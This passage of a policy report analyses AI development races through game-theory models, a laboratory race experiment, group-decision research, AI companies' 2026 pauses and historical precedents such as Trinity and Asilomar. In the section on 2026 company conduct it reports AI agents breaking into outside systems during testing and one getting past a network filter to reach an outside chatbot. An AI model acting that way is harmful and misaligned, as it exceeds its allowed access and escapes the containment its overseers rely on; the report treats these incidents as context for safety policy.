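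He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive if its enemy doesn't either, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes it more reluctant to strike. In the AI race he describes, waiting offers no such protection.

The same calculation shows why fear can hurry a developer that thinks it is safer than its rival. Suppose it puts the chance of disaster at 20% if it launches and 25% if its rival does. Its advantage from going first then grows by L multiplied by the difference, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The advantage rises from 14 to 19 if L is 100, and to 64 if L is 1,000. Both rivals can reason this way at once, though they can't both be the safer one. Many people hope a limited accident would make developers more cautious, but Tan concludes that it could make such rivals race harder unless it also led governments to change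 the incentives.

### Where the cancellation fails

The algebra is correct, but it compares leading with following and leaves out the case in which nobody launches. Tan takes it as given that the rival will go ahead. Suppose instead that it will do so only with probability q. The developer who waits then expects to lose q times pL, and the advantage of going first becomes

(1 − p)G − I − (1 − q)pL.

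The disaster drops out of the developer's decision only if q, the chance of a rival launch, is exactly 1. If q is even slightly lower, a worse disaster gives the developer more reason to wait, as common sense would suggest. In the example with L at 100, the developer should wait if it puts q below 30%. With L at 1,000, it should wait unless it puts q above 93%.

The number of competitors partly determines how close q comes to 1. If one rival has a 10% chance of launching, the developer waits even in the milder case. If four rivals each have a 10% chance and decide independently, the chance that at least one launches is 34%, and the developer launches first. Tan says his result carries over to many players, and because more rivals raise q, it probably describes a crowded race better than a contest between two.

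Tan also mentions a 2025 model from which Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation drew the opposite conclusion. They found that mutual restraint can be stable once the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since their players are deciding whether to start racing and his have already started. The distinction is fair, but it means we can't use his theorem to determine whether a given pair of companies is already too far into a race to stop.

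A second assumption is that disaster is equally likely whoever launches. Tan himself supposes that safety improves with research time, so a developer that waits may gain some protection if its rival needs another year. Suppose a year's work would cut the chance of disaster from 20% to 12%. With L at 1,000, letting the slower rival launch reduces expected losses by 80, more than the 14 gained by going first. With L at 100, it reduces them by only 8, so the developer still launches. The cancellation is therefore most convincing when the rivals would be ready to launch at about the same time.

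Company leaders talk as if their rivals' choices could change. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, was asked if he would support a pause that all his competitors were sure to join, and he answered, "I think so" (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Amodei said he would prefer that too, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. These statements are not binding. But if they are even partly sincere, each firm's choices depend on what it sees the others do, and a model needs to let the firms respond to one another.

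### A race against a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about their own profits. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0, which is a pause, and 1, which is a full race. Its capability is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold, the level of capability that the world can handle, rises at a constant speed g, strictly between 0 and 1. Firms that race will therefore eventually exceed the threshold, while firms that move at speed g can keep pace with it.

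There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. The hazard stays the same or rises as the leader moves further above the threshold, and it continues during a pause because existing models are still too capable. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

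Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α for each unit of its own progress and shrinks at rate β for each unit of its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways of behaving. A firm with the racing strategy goes at full speed whatever happens. The pacing strategy (pacing means slowing capability gains so that safety can keep up) depends on a firm's position:

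- A firm that is behind races to catch up.
- A firm that is ahead works out the best moment to stop, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. On the threshold it moves at speed g.
- Tied firms race while they are below the threshold and move at speed g once they reach it. If they are a little above it, they pause until safety arrives. If they are too far above it, they race.

The question is when each strategy is an equilibrium in the paper's strict sense, meaning that a firm has no reason to change course from any position the race could reach.

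### A worked case with a constant hazard

The simplest case has the same hazard, λ, everywhere above the threshold. Start with two tied firms exactly on it. If both pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) with no danger, and each firm is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times its current yearly profit. If both race, profits grow at the faster rate α − β but may stop at any time, and each is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). Joint pacing pays at least as well as joint racing when

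λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth the two firms give up by slowing down together. With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.2, profits grow by 20% a year in a race and 10% a year at the safe pace, so pacing is better for both firms once the hazard is at least 10% a year.

This 10% is also the paper's lower equilibrium cutoff: pacing can last only if the hazard is at or above it. Racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard passes a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α. If α is 0.5, β is 0.3 and r is 0.3, this upper cutoff is 25% a year.

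| Hazard per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 years' profit | 5 years' profit | Racing only |
| 15% | 4 years' profit | 5 years' profit | Racing and pacing |
| 30% | 2.5 years' profit | 5 years' profit | Pacing only |

Below 10%, a firm that races does at least as well as it would in a joint race, however its rival responds. Even a joint race is better for the firm than pacing, so no promise to pace is believable. Above 25%, even a leader whose rival never slows down gains by slowing for a while, because the safe interval is worth more to it than the ground it loses.

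Between the two cutoffs, both firms may race even though they would be better off if both paced. When two firms slow together, each loses 25 percentage points of growth from its own progress but regains 15 because its rival also does it less harm, for a net loss of 10 points. A firm that slows alone loses the full 25. In a numerical example with a rising hazard, Fudenberg and Koh calculate that a leader facing a relentless rival would earn 0.3448 by racing at once and 0.3396 by pacing until the rival caught up. The difference is only 1.5%, but it is enough to make the leader race.

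Firms in this middle region need some way to settle on the better equilibrium. One way is for both to pace until either firm races, with the threat that both will then race forever. The threat is credible, even though carrying it out endangers the firm that makes it, because racing is each firm's best reply to a rival that races.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, they fall to 4% and 10%, because firms that wait for safety give up less growth. If g is only 0.1, they rise to 18% and 45%. Companies are therefore most willing to pace when doing so sacrifices the least growth, which is not necessarily when the world most needs them to.

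Whether firms race also depends on where they start. Two tied firms already above the threshold must go through a dangerous pause before they are safe. By the paper's formulas, they will wait only if safety is less than about a year away when the hazard is 15%, or up to 2.3 years away when it is 30%, in the region labelled "pacing only". If safety is further behind than that, even firms following the pacing strategy will race forever.

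An equilibrium among firms also leaves out losses to everyone else. At a hazard of 9% a year, these two firms would race, and the chance of disaster within ten years would be 59%. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace if they also cared about losses to society.

The firms in the model also know the hazard and agree about it, but real developers do not. If one firm believes the hazard is 15% and the other believes it is 5%, the second expects to gain by racing whatever the first does. The more optimistic developer can again decide for both, and the cautious one now has a commercial reason to follow. Laboratory tests of race behaviour could show whether people in this position really calculate this way.

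### What rivals cannot see

In the analysis so far, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. In practice, a company may use an AI model internally for months before releasing it, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the new capability. A firm that breaks a mutual slowdown can race unnoticed for the length of the lag. By the time its rival responds, the firm has a lead that the rival can never close.

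With the figures from the worked case, this is how long the lag can be before pacing breaks down:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 10% | None |
| 12% | About 8 months |
| 15% | About 1.8 years |
| 20% | About 4.6 years |
| 25% or more | Any length |

Secrecy is most damaging when the firms are only just willing to pace. Joint racing, by contrast, is an equilibrium at every hazard and every lag, at least in the weaker sense that neither firm gains by departing from the plan at the outset. Firms may benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, perhaps through an embedded evaluator (an outside examiner with continuing, employee-like access).

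They also assume that a hidden model creates no danger until it is deployed. That is hard to accept after the incidents of 2026, when models under test broke into outside systems. If internal use is dangerous, a company that cheats by racing in secret is at risk sooner, so it should be a little less tempted to cheat. Everyone else is worse off, because they face a danger they don't know about.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, written two months earlier, is less reassuring about transparency. In its model, a firm that stops can never start again. The danger comes from developing the technology, so it ends when the last firm stops. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at the point where a firm left alone would also stop because more profit is no longer worth the risk. Either firm can then safely stop first, knowing the other will follow. If firms learn of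 a stop too slowly, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium.

In a version of the model where each firm suspects that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low, and two rational firms almost always stop when trust is high. At intermediate levels either can happen, and better monitoring may at first do harm. A firm that expects to learn fairly soon whether its rival has stopped is tempted to continue until it knows. Both firms may do this, in which case neither keeps a promise to stop at once. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is faster still.

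### Transparency, shared profits and liability

Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh less than their conclusions suggest. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm tied with a rival that will race whatever happens can't reduce the hazard by slowing down, because the rival still sets the frontier. The firm would only lose profit, so fear of disaster doesn't affect its choice, as in Tan's model. The hazard can restrain firms in the later model because a leader can lower it by slowing down, and a rival may respond by slowing down too. Both firms also earn profits until a disaster occurs, so they have something to lose, whereas Tan's follower has only its safety left.

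Each result therefore suits a different stage, and the same company might pace for years and then race. Companies that release one model after another, watch each other closely and earn money throughout resemble the firms that can learn to pace. Tan's argument is more persuasive if one launch would settle the contest for good, as some people expect of recursive self-improvement (AI systems building more capable successors with less and less human work).

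This helps to explain the conflicting advice about transparency. Armstrong and colleagues found that information raises the risk because it shows teams how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh argue that it can lower the risk by showing each firm that the other is holding back. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the race early on by showing that no rival is near, but later a laggard that saw its rival about to win might rush out an unsafe system. *Who's Driving?* also argues that cooperation depends on affordable checks and credible punishment, though it only sketches a proof. If these arguments are right, disclosing whether a company is keeping to an agreed pace would be better than publishing exactly how far it has got.

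Sharing the prize reduces the fear of coming second. In Tan's example, the follower would need 40% of the prize for the rivals' choice to match the planner's when L is 100, and 49% when L is 1,000. That is a lot for a winner to give up, and it would not change a developer's belief that it is the safer one. With L at 1,000 and the earlier estimates of 20% and 25%, a developer offered an equal split would still prefer to go first, by a margin of about 41.

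Fudenberg and Koh do not model profit-sharing, but its effect on nearly tied firms follows from their profit formula. If each firm gave the other an eighth of its profits, α would fall from 0.5 to 0.4 and β from 0.3 to 0.2, and racing would stop being an equilibrium at a hazard of 20% instead of 25%. If they exchanged three-eighths, it would stop at 10%, and firms would no longer race against their own interest at any hazard. Profit-sharing can therefore prevent a race that neither firm wants, but it would not stop firms from racing at hazards below 10%, where both want to race. That cutoff would stay the same because sharing leaves α − β unchanged.

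The danger cancels out because leader and follower would lose the same amount, so liability that falls only on the leader undoes the cancellation. Tan calculates that the penalty should be twice L, to cover both rivals' losses. Nobody could collect that after a global catastrophe, so he proposes a deposit that a developer forfeits if it launches without an independent safety certificate. In his formula, however, the developer loses the deposit only if the AI turns out to be misaligned. If the developer lost it for any uncertified launch, as he describes, a much smaller deposit would be enough. With a 20% chance of disaster, a certain loss of 40 deters a developer as much as a 20% chance of losing 200.

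A penalty for disaster would also discourage a firm that races because it trusts itself more than its rivals, since it would have to pay like any other firm. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if a disaster cost a firm a further sum equal to its own remaining value, the firm would treat a hazard of 8% as if it were 16%. That would make pacing possible but would not rule out racing. However, a firm whose whole value is already at stake has nothing more to pledge, so the money would have to come from insurers, investors or a deposit made before the dangerous work began.

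## How do people, groups and companies behave when speed and safety conflict?

The race models in the previous section show what a calculating competitor would do. Real people, committees and companies may act differently. Laboratory studies can isolate one cause of their behavior at a time, but they use strangers and small sums of money, while AI companies face high stakes and many causes at once.

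### A laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online and asked each to play a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players simultaneously chose a Safe or an Unsafe step. A Safe step moved a player forward by 1 and an Unsafe step by 1.5. An Unsafe step also immediately earned 2.4 points against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, while a Safe step earned 1 and 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

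At the end of the race, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's steps that were Unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. A winner who chose Unsafe half the time in the 60% version therefore faced a 30% risk. Players who lost the race kept their small earnings and faced no risk of a setback.

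The table applies these rules to a race of nine rounds, the expected length, and gives each player's expected points.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One always Unsafe, one always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 61 each | 109 and 5 |
| 60% | 59 each | 27 each | 49 and 5 |
| 90% | 59 each | 7 each | 12 and 5 |

At 10% there is hardly a dilemma, since two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones. In the other versions, both players would gain a great deal from mutual restraint. But a player who stays Safe against a reckless rival earns only 5 points, less than they would by being reckless too, even at 90%. A player can also do well by cheating a little. Taking one Unsafe step in nine against a rival who takes none earns about 103 points at 60% and 99 at 90%.

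Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 338 players and 2,888 decisions. Before collecting data, they registered a prediction that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. Instead, players chose Unsafe about equally often, 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%, a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations.

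The researchers added the 10% version later, and its Unsafe rate was 64.0%, about a third of a standard deviation higher than in the other two. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the 10% players took part in a separate wave and 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version. The level of risk has no significant effect once the analysis controls for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

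Players' appetite for risk did not predict whether they played Unsafe either. Before the race, each player had shown that appetite by choosing one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. If this result carried over to AI companies, replacing a daring leader with a cautious one would change little while the race continued. But one choice over at most £1.40 is a crude measure of appetite for risk, and nobody knows how well it predicts decisions about a catastrophe.

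The rival's last move was a better predictor. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. The effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance in the researchers' preregistered model, which allows for some pairs being more reckless overall than others.

The evidence that players take more risks when they fall behind, the idea in the paper's title, is weaker. If both players had chosen Safe in the previous step, each step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe in one of the two fullest models (p = 0.048). In the other, the odds were about 21% lower, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.113). If a player's own last step was Unsafe, the estimates instead link being ahead with slightly more risk-taking. The rules also encourage a trailing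 player to gamble, because a player who loses anyway is no worse off for having chosen Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han say that they looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, and that the patterns are associations rather than proven causes.

### What private risk leaves out

In this game, a setback hurts only the winner who took the risk. If a disaster struck both players, a player might hold back for the other's sake, but, as in Tan's model, caution would no longer protect a player from a reckless rival. The experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger. Everyone also played against a rival, so the results describe how people respond to each other during a race but do not measure how much risk the race itself adds.

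Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the same game to seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026). Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models, with two Claude models at 22% and 33%. Individual people varied widely, while most of the models kept to a few patterns. The researchers also told the models what sort of executive to be, and the boldest description raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points compared with the most cautious one. A smaller model, tested separately, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The comparison is exploratory, and language models look like poor stand-ins for people in this kind of research.

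### Are groups more cautious than individuals?

The voting calculations earlier in this report treated each member's opinion as fixed, but boards and committees talk before they vote, and talk changes opinions. In 1961 James Stoner, then a master's student at MIT, tested the common belief that committees are cautious. His participants read twelve stories in which someone had to choose between a safe option and a more attractive risky one. In one, an engineer with a secure job could move to a better-paid post at a new firm that might fail. Each participant wrote down the lowest chance of success at which they would recommend the risky option. They then discussed the stories in groups and had to agree on an answer.

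The groups accepted lower chances of success than their members had accepted on average, an effect psychologists called the "risky shift". Michael Wallach, Nathan Kogan and Daryl Bem found it again in 1962 in groups of men and groups of women, and showed that members' private opinions had also moved toward risk. The shift was usually small, less than one chance in ten.

The name "risky shift" soon proved misleading, because some stories consistently moved groups towards caution. One was about a couple deciding whether to marry despite sharp disagreements, and in 1968 Stoner published new stories designed to have the same effect. In 1969, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found that the shift was not specific to risk. French schoolboys who mostly admired Charles de Gaulle admired him more after a discussion, and their mostly critical view of Americans became more critical. David Myers and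 Helmut Lamm reviewed the field in 1976 and described a general pattern called group polarisation, in which discussion tends to push a group further in the direction it already leaned.

There are two main explanations for the shift. The first is persuasive arguments: a group that leans towards risk will produce more arguments for risk, and each member hears some for the first time. The second is social comparison: people compare themselves with others, and if the group admires boldness, members don't want to be less bold than the rest. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis combined 33 independent results from 21 articles and found an average correlation with the shift of about 0.75 for persuasive arguments and 0.44 for social comparison. These correlations measure how well each explanation performed in studies designed to test it, not how far a typical group shifts.

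Groups sometimes end up at least as extreme as their most extreme member was at the start. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman (2000) ran about 500 mock juries of six people each. In 27% of them, the jury agreed on damages at least as high as the highest figure any member had favoured beforehand. Setting damages at the median of the members' initial figures would have prevented this.

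Robert Shupp and Arlington Williams (2008) asked individuals and groups of three to value lotteries played for real money. The average group was more cautious than the average individual when the chance of losing was large, and somewhat bolder when it was small. Groups also differed less from one another than individuals did. Averaging alone would produce much of that, since the averages of three randomly chosen people have a standard deviation 42% lower than that of individuals.

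This finding supports the earlier case for letting a group decide instead of one leader. But polarisation can move the whole group away from what the public would accept. Five founders who already favour building quickly may talk one another into going faster, and a panel of worried officials may become more cautious than the evidence warrants. Including members with opposite leanings can help. Amiram Vinokur and Eugene Burnstein found in 1978 that discussion brought two opposing camps within a group closer together. None of these studies involved decisions that put outsiders' lives at risk, so they are more useful for choosing a board's members than for predicting how much risk it would accept.

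### What companies did alone in 2026

Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind the dangers of its models. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Like OpenAI's 2025 exception for "critical risk" models, the new rule depends on what rivals are doing.

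In the same months, Anthropic was holding back a powerful model called Mythos. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, Amodei wrote in October that the company had waited from February to June and had probably given up much of its several-month lead. A company that has dropped a general promise to wait can evidently still choose to wait in a particular case.

OpenAI's pauses followed security failures. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it halted for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra*, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. On 20 September, an agent in training got past a network filter and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause other training of its most capable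 models, along with evaluations and uses that gave them access to tools. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that on 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its researchers' safety concerns. The main evidence for this last halt is press reporting, which began with the Wall Street Journal.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining (the initial stage of training) for its next frontier model in January instead of November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that the delay was at least six weeks, that no security incident had prompted it, and that the company would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

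Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October supports the basic claim. In it, the company told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month, and warned that such delays could leave it behind its competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). The reasons given differ slightly: the prospectus refers to protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, whereas Amodei also mentioned alignment, or making the model behave as people intend. The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, but accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

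Anthropic also took several smaller steps. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable ones, although safety research is exempt. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic says it moved more than 100 employees from capabilities teams to safety and alignment.

Companies kept releasing new models throughout this period. Anthropic itself released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weaker source than a company announcement. A Google manager had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, so Google knew about the development Amodei feared when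 it released those models.

### Character or racing pressure?

Racing pressure is easiest to see in Anthropic's February decision to remove its original promise, because the policy now refers to competitors. The same founders made the promise and removed it, so a change of leadership cannot explain the decision, though they may also have changed their minds about the danger. The prospectus supports the racing explanation. On his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will slow development only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement.

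Amodei's earlier decisions allow a rough comparison of one leader over time. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. Anthropic later held back Mythos for about four months, and the latest delay is six weeks so far. The delays have become shorter as competition has grown, which is consistent with racing pressure. But the first two postponed the release of a finished model, while the third postponed the start of training. Each week of delay also gives up more progress than it used to. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay now is roughly equivalent to a twelve-week delay then.

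The companies also behaved differently from one another, which looks more like a matter of character. Google had much the same rivals as Anthropic and OpenAI, and KTVU notes that in September it too disclosed that one of its models had broken into other companies' systems during a test. Google then released four models, while Anthropic delayed one and OpenAI shelved one. If the race alone determined conduct, the three should have acted alike.

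But they may not have been in the same position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described Anthropic as winning the race, and a leader can slow down more easily than a company that is behind. The laboratory game weakly supports this, since players who were ahead sometimes took fewer risks. Mowshowitz, however, thought Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter. As long as observers disagree about who is ahead, it is hard to know whether a company delays because it is careful or because it has a comfortable lead.

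Besides any personal or competitive reasons to pause, companies could use a pause to reassure customers, investors and legislators after a summer of break-ins. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. An index provider was adding the shares to its indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy, so the rise does not prove that investors welcomed the delay. But they can hardly have expected it to cost the company much. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI argued that people should judge Anthropic by its actions, and said that the only federal bill it had supported included none of the limits Amodei was now proposing (Common Dreams, 2026).

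Amodei's "Race to the Top" theory makes personal and competitive causes still harder to separate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that a careful company attracts staff and customers, and its rivals then copy its methods. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be safe. If so, Amodei's belief in this theory is another personal belief that intensifies the race, like the founders' distrust of their rivals.

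The record covers only a few companies and omits any pauses they kept secret or considered and rejected. A cleaner comparison would need a new chief executive facing the same rivals, or the same chief executive after a strong rival had dropped out. Neither happened in 2026. The decision Anthropic will make in January may be a partial test. If Google or OpenAI is clearly ahead by then and Anthropic still extends its delay, racing pressure will explain less of its conduct than the February decision suggested.

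## How did earlier scientists decide on risks that others would share?

Physicists and biologists faced decisions about risks to others decades before AI companies existed. Their decisions are easier to judge than those about AI in 2026, because the people involved have described what they did, and later experiments have measured some of the dangers they could only estimate at the time.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

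In the summer of 1942, a few physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, feared that the heat of the explosion would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which releases energy. If each burst of fusion heated enough fresh air to cause another, the reaction would spread around the planet. Hans Bethe, later head of theory at the Los Alamos laboratory, recalled the group as "maybe eight physicists or so" in a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

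J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* recounts how Compton drove him to a lake to talk in secret. By Compton's account, cited in Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024), the two men concluded that it would take further experiments to confirm that the air would not ignite. But nobody had measured the relevant reactions by the first bomb test, Trinity, in July 1945, so the physicists relied on calculation. Bethe had worked through the problem in 1942, found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and soon convinced Teller and Oppenheimer.

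The best-known calculation is in a secret report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946, a year after Trinity, so it may differ from what the physicists had relied on for the test. They compared how fast fusing nitrogen would heat the air with how fast the air would lose that heat. They deliberately exaggerated the heating by assuming that nuclei fuse far more readily than was likely. The air loses heat because nuclei pass energy to electrons, which emit it as X-rays that escape through the air.

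Dividing the loss by the gain gives what they called the safety factor. A fire can sustain itself only if the factor is below 1. It is in the thousands at lower temperatures but falls to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. For the factor to fall that low, the bomb would have had to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius to that temperature. According to Wiescher and Langanke, nuclear explosions heat the air to only a few million degrees. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge measured the reactions, though for security reasons nobody told them directly why the data mattered. They found that fusion was even less likely than the 1946 report had assumed.

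### Compton's three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had proved greater than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds no basis for such a number in the 1946 report. Bethe first wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, but in 2000 he told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made up the figure. Kent thinks Compton probably did give Buck the figure, because Compton never corrected her article. Retellings disagree about the number, which Horgan gives as one in three million.

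The three-in-a-million figure is worthless as physics but still interesting as a statement of how much risk Compton would accept. By the formula G/(G + L), someone who accepts at most that risk treats the loss as about 333,000 times as large as the gain. Aaronson's 2% for AI implies a ratio of 49. Even Compton's limit would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people. Buck also quoted Compton as saying that Nazi slavery would be better than taking the chance at all, which, taken literally, rules out any risk.

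Whatever risk limit the physicists used, they chose it for everyone. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, notes that Congress knew little of the project's existence or purpose. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that secrecy prevented external review and that the scientists badly wanted the bomb to work. He suggests that a second team could have analysed the problem separately, or that a "red team" could have argued for stopping. The scientists also faced a deadline, because President Truman wanted to know whether he had the weapon when he met Stalin at Potsdam. Hours before the test, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) reports that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was displeased at first but later decided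 that the joke had calmed people's nerves.

Ord doubts that such calculations deserved full confidence. In 1954 the same laboratory predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield 5 megatons, but it yielded about three times as much because the designers had assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. A threefold error would not have ignited the atmosphere, but overlooking a reaction is a different kind of mistake from getting a known one slightly wrong. Konopinski and his colleagues admitted that there might be some more complicated way for the atmosphere to burn.

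Later measurements confirmed the physics behind the decision to go ahead with the Trinity test, which is better evidence that the physicists decided well than the test's harmless outcome. The outcome doesn't show that they did, because a test with a one-in-ten chance of disaster would still have gone well nine times out of ten, and nobody would have survived a disaster to record it. In October 1945, Teller told Fermi that Trinity had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. He was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a reason to draw the contrast.

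The physicists also believed they were racing Germany. If Teller's fear had been justified, a German bomb could have ignited the atmosphere just as an American one could, so the danger would have remained if only the Americans had stopped. They would have had to persuade Germany, in the middle of a war, that the danger was real. Germany had decided in 1942 against a project on the American scale, but Ord still considers the race reasonable on the evidence available then. Saunders concludes that anyone who joins a race should write down in advance what would make them leave it, and keep checking whether the rival is close.

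### An outsider checks the physicists

Physicists faced a similar question around 2000, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to open a new particle collider. Some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert everything it touched into more matter of the same kind. Two groups of physicists gave theoretical reasons why this would not happen. They also used the survival of the Moon and stars, which cosmic rays have bombarded for billions of years, to calculate upper limits on the risk.

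One group of physicists put the risk from ten years of operation below 2 in 100 million and concluded that Brookhaven's collider could run safely for 500 million years. Kent, who was not involved in the project, pointed out that over 500 million years the same limit adds up to certainty. Even over ten years, with six billion people alive, it allowed for up to 120 expected deaths. The other group's weakest limit allowed for 60,000. These were upper limits, and the true risk may have been zero, but the physicists had claimed that the limits were reassuring on their own. After Kent's criticism, the second group withdrew that claim and relied on theory instead. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought new authorisation based on the revised paper.

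He wanted society to agree on an acceptable risk before such experiments took place, with help from experts who had no stake in them. Based on a comparison with official radiation limits, he thought the chance of global catastrophe should be no more than about one in a million billion per year. Few experiments could be shown to meet this standard, and AI companies do not come close to it.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

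Biologists in the 1970s could discuss their fears openly. In Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, the graduate student Janet Mertz was working on a plan to put DNA from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the first safety conference, held in 1973 at Asilomar in California, to this plan. Berg gave the experiment up. But the technique soon became easier, and other scientists began asking for plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. Some wanted to do exactly what Berg had given up two years earlier, so his restraint alone had protected nobody. "I was really shocked," he told Time in *DOOMSDAY*.

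Berg and a small committee therefore published a letter in July 1974 asking all scientists to pause experiments that would insert DNA from animal tumour viruses or make bacteria more toxic or resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

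At a second Asilomar conference in February 1975, about 150 scientists met with lawyers and journalists. They had almost no data on the danger. Philippe Kourilsky, a participant quoted in *Trust in Science*, asked how anyone could find out "without taking a minimum of risk". To address this, the conference settled on containment. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, researchers were to build it into each experiment's design and match it to the estimated risk. The participants defined four levels of physical containment and also proposed using weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded and prohibited the experiments it considered most dangerous. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) shows that the European Molecular Biology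 Organization helped shape guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic.

Several things made the pause easier to keep. Only a limited number of laboratories could do the work, their leaders knew one another, and most of the American laboratories depended on NIH grants. A scientist who ignored the letter risked losing reputation and funding. The pause covered a few kinds of experiment and lasted about seven months, until a conference that everyone knew was coming. Almost no one was making money from the technique yet.

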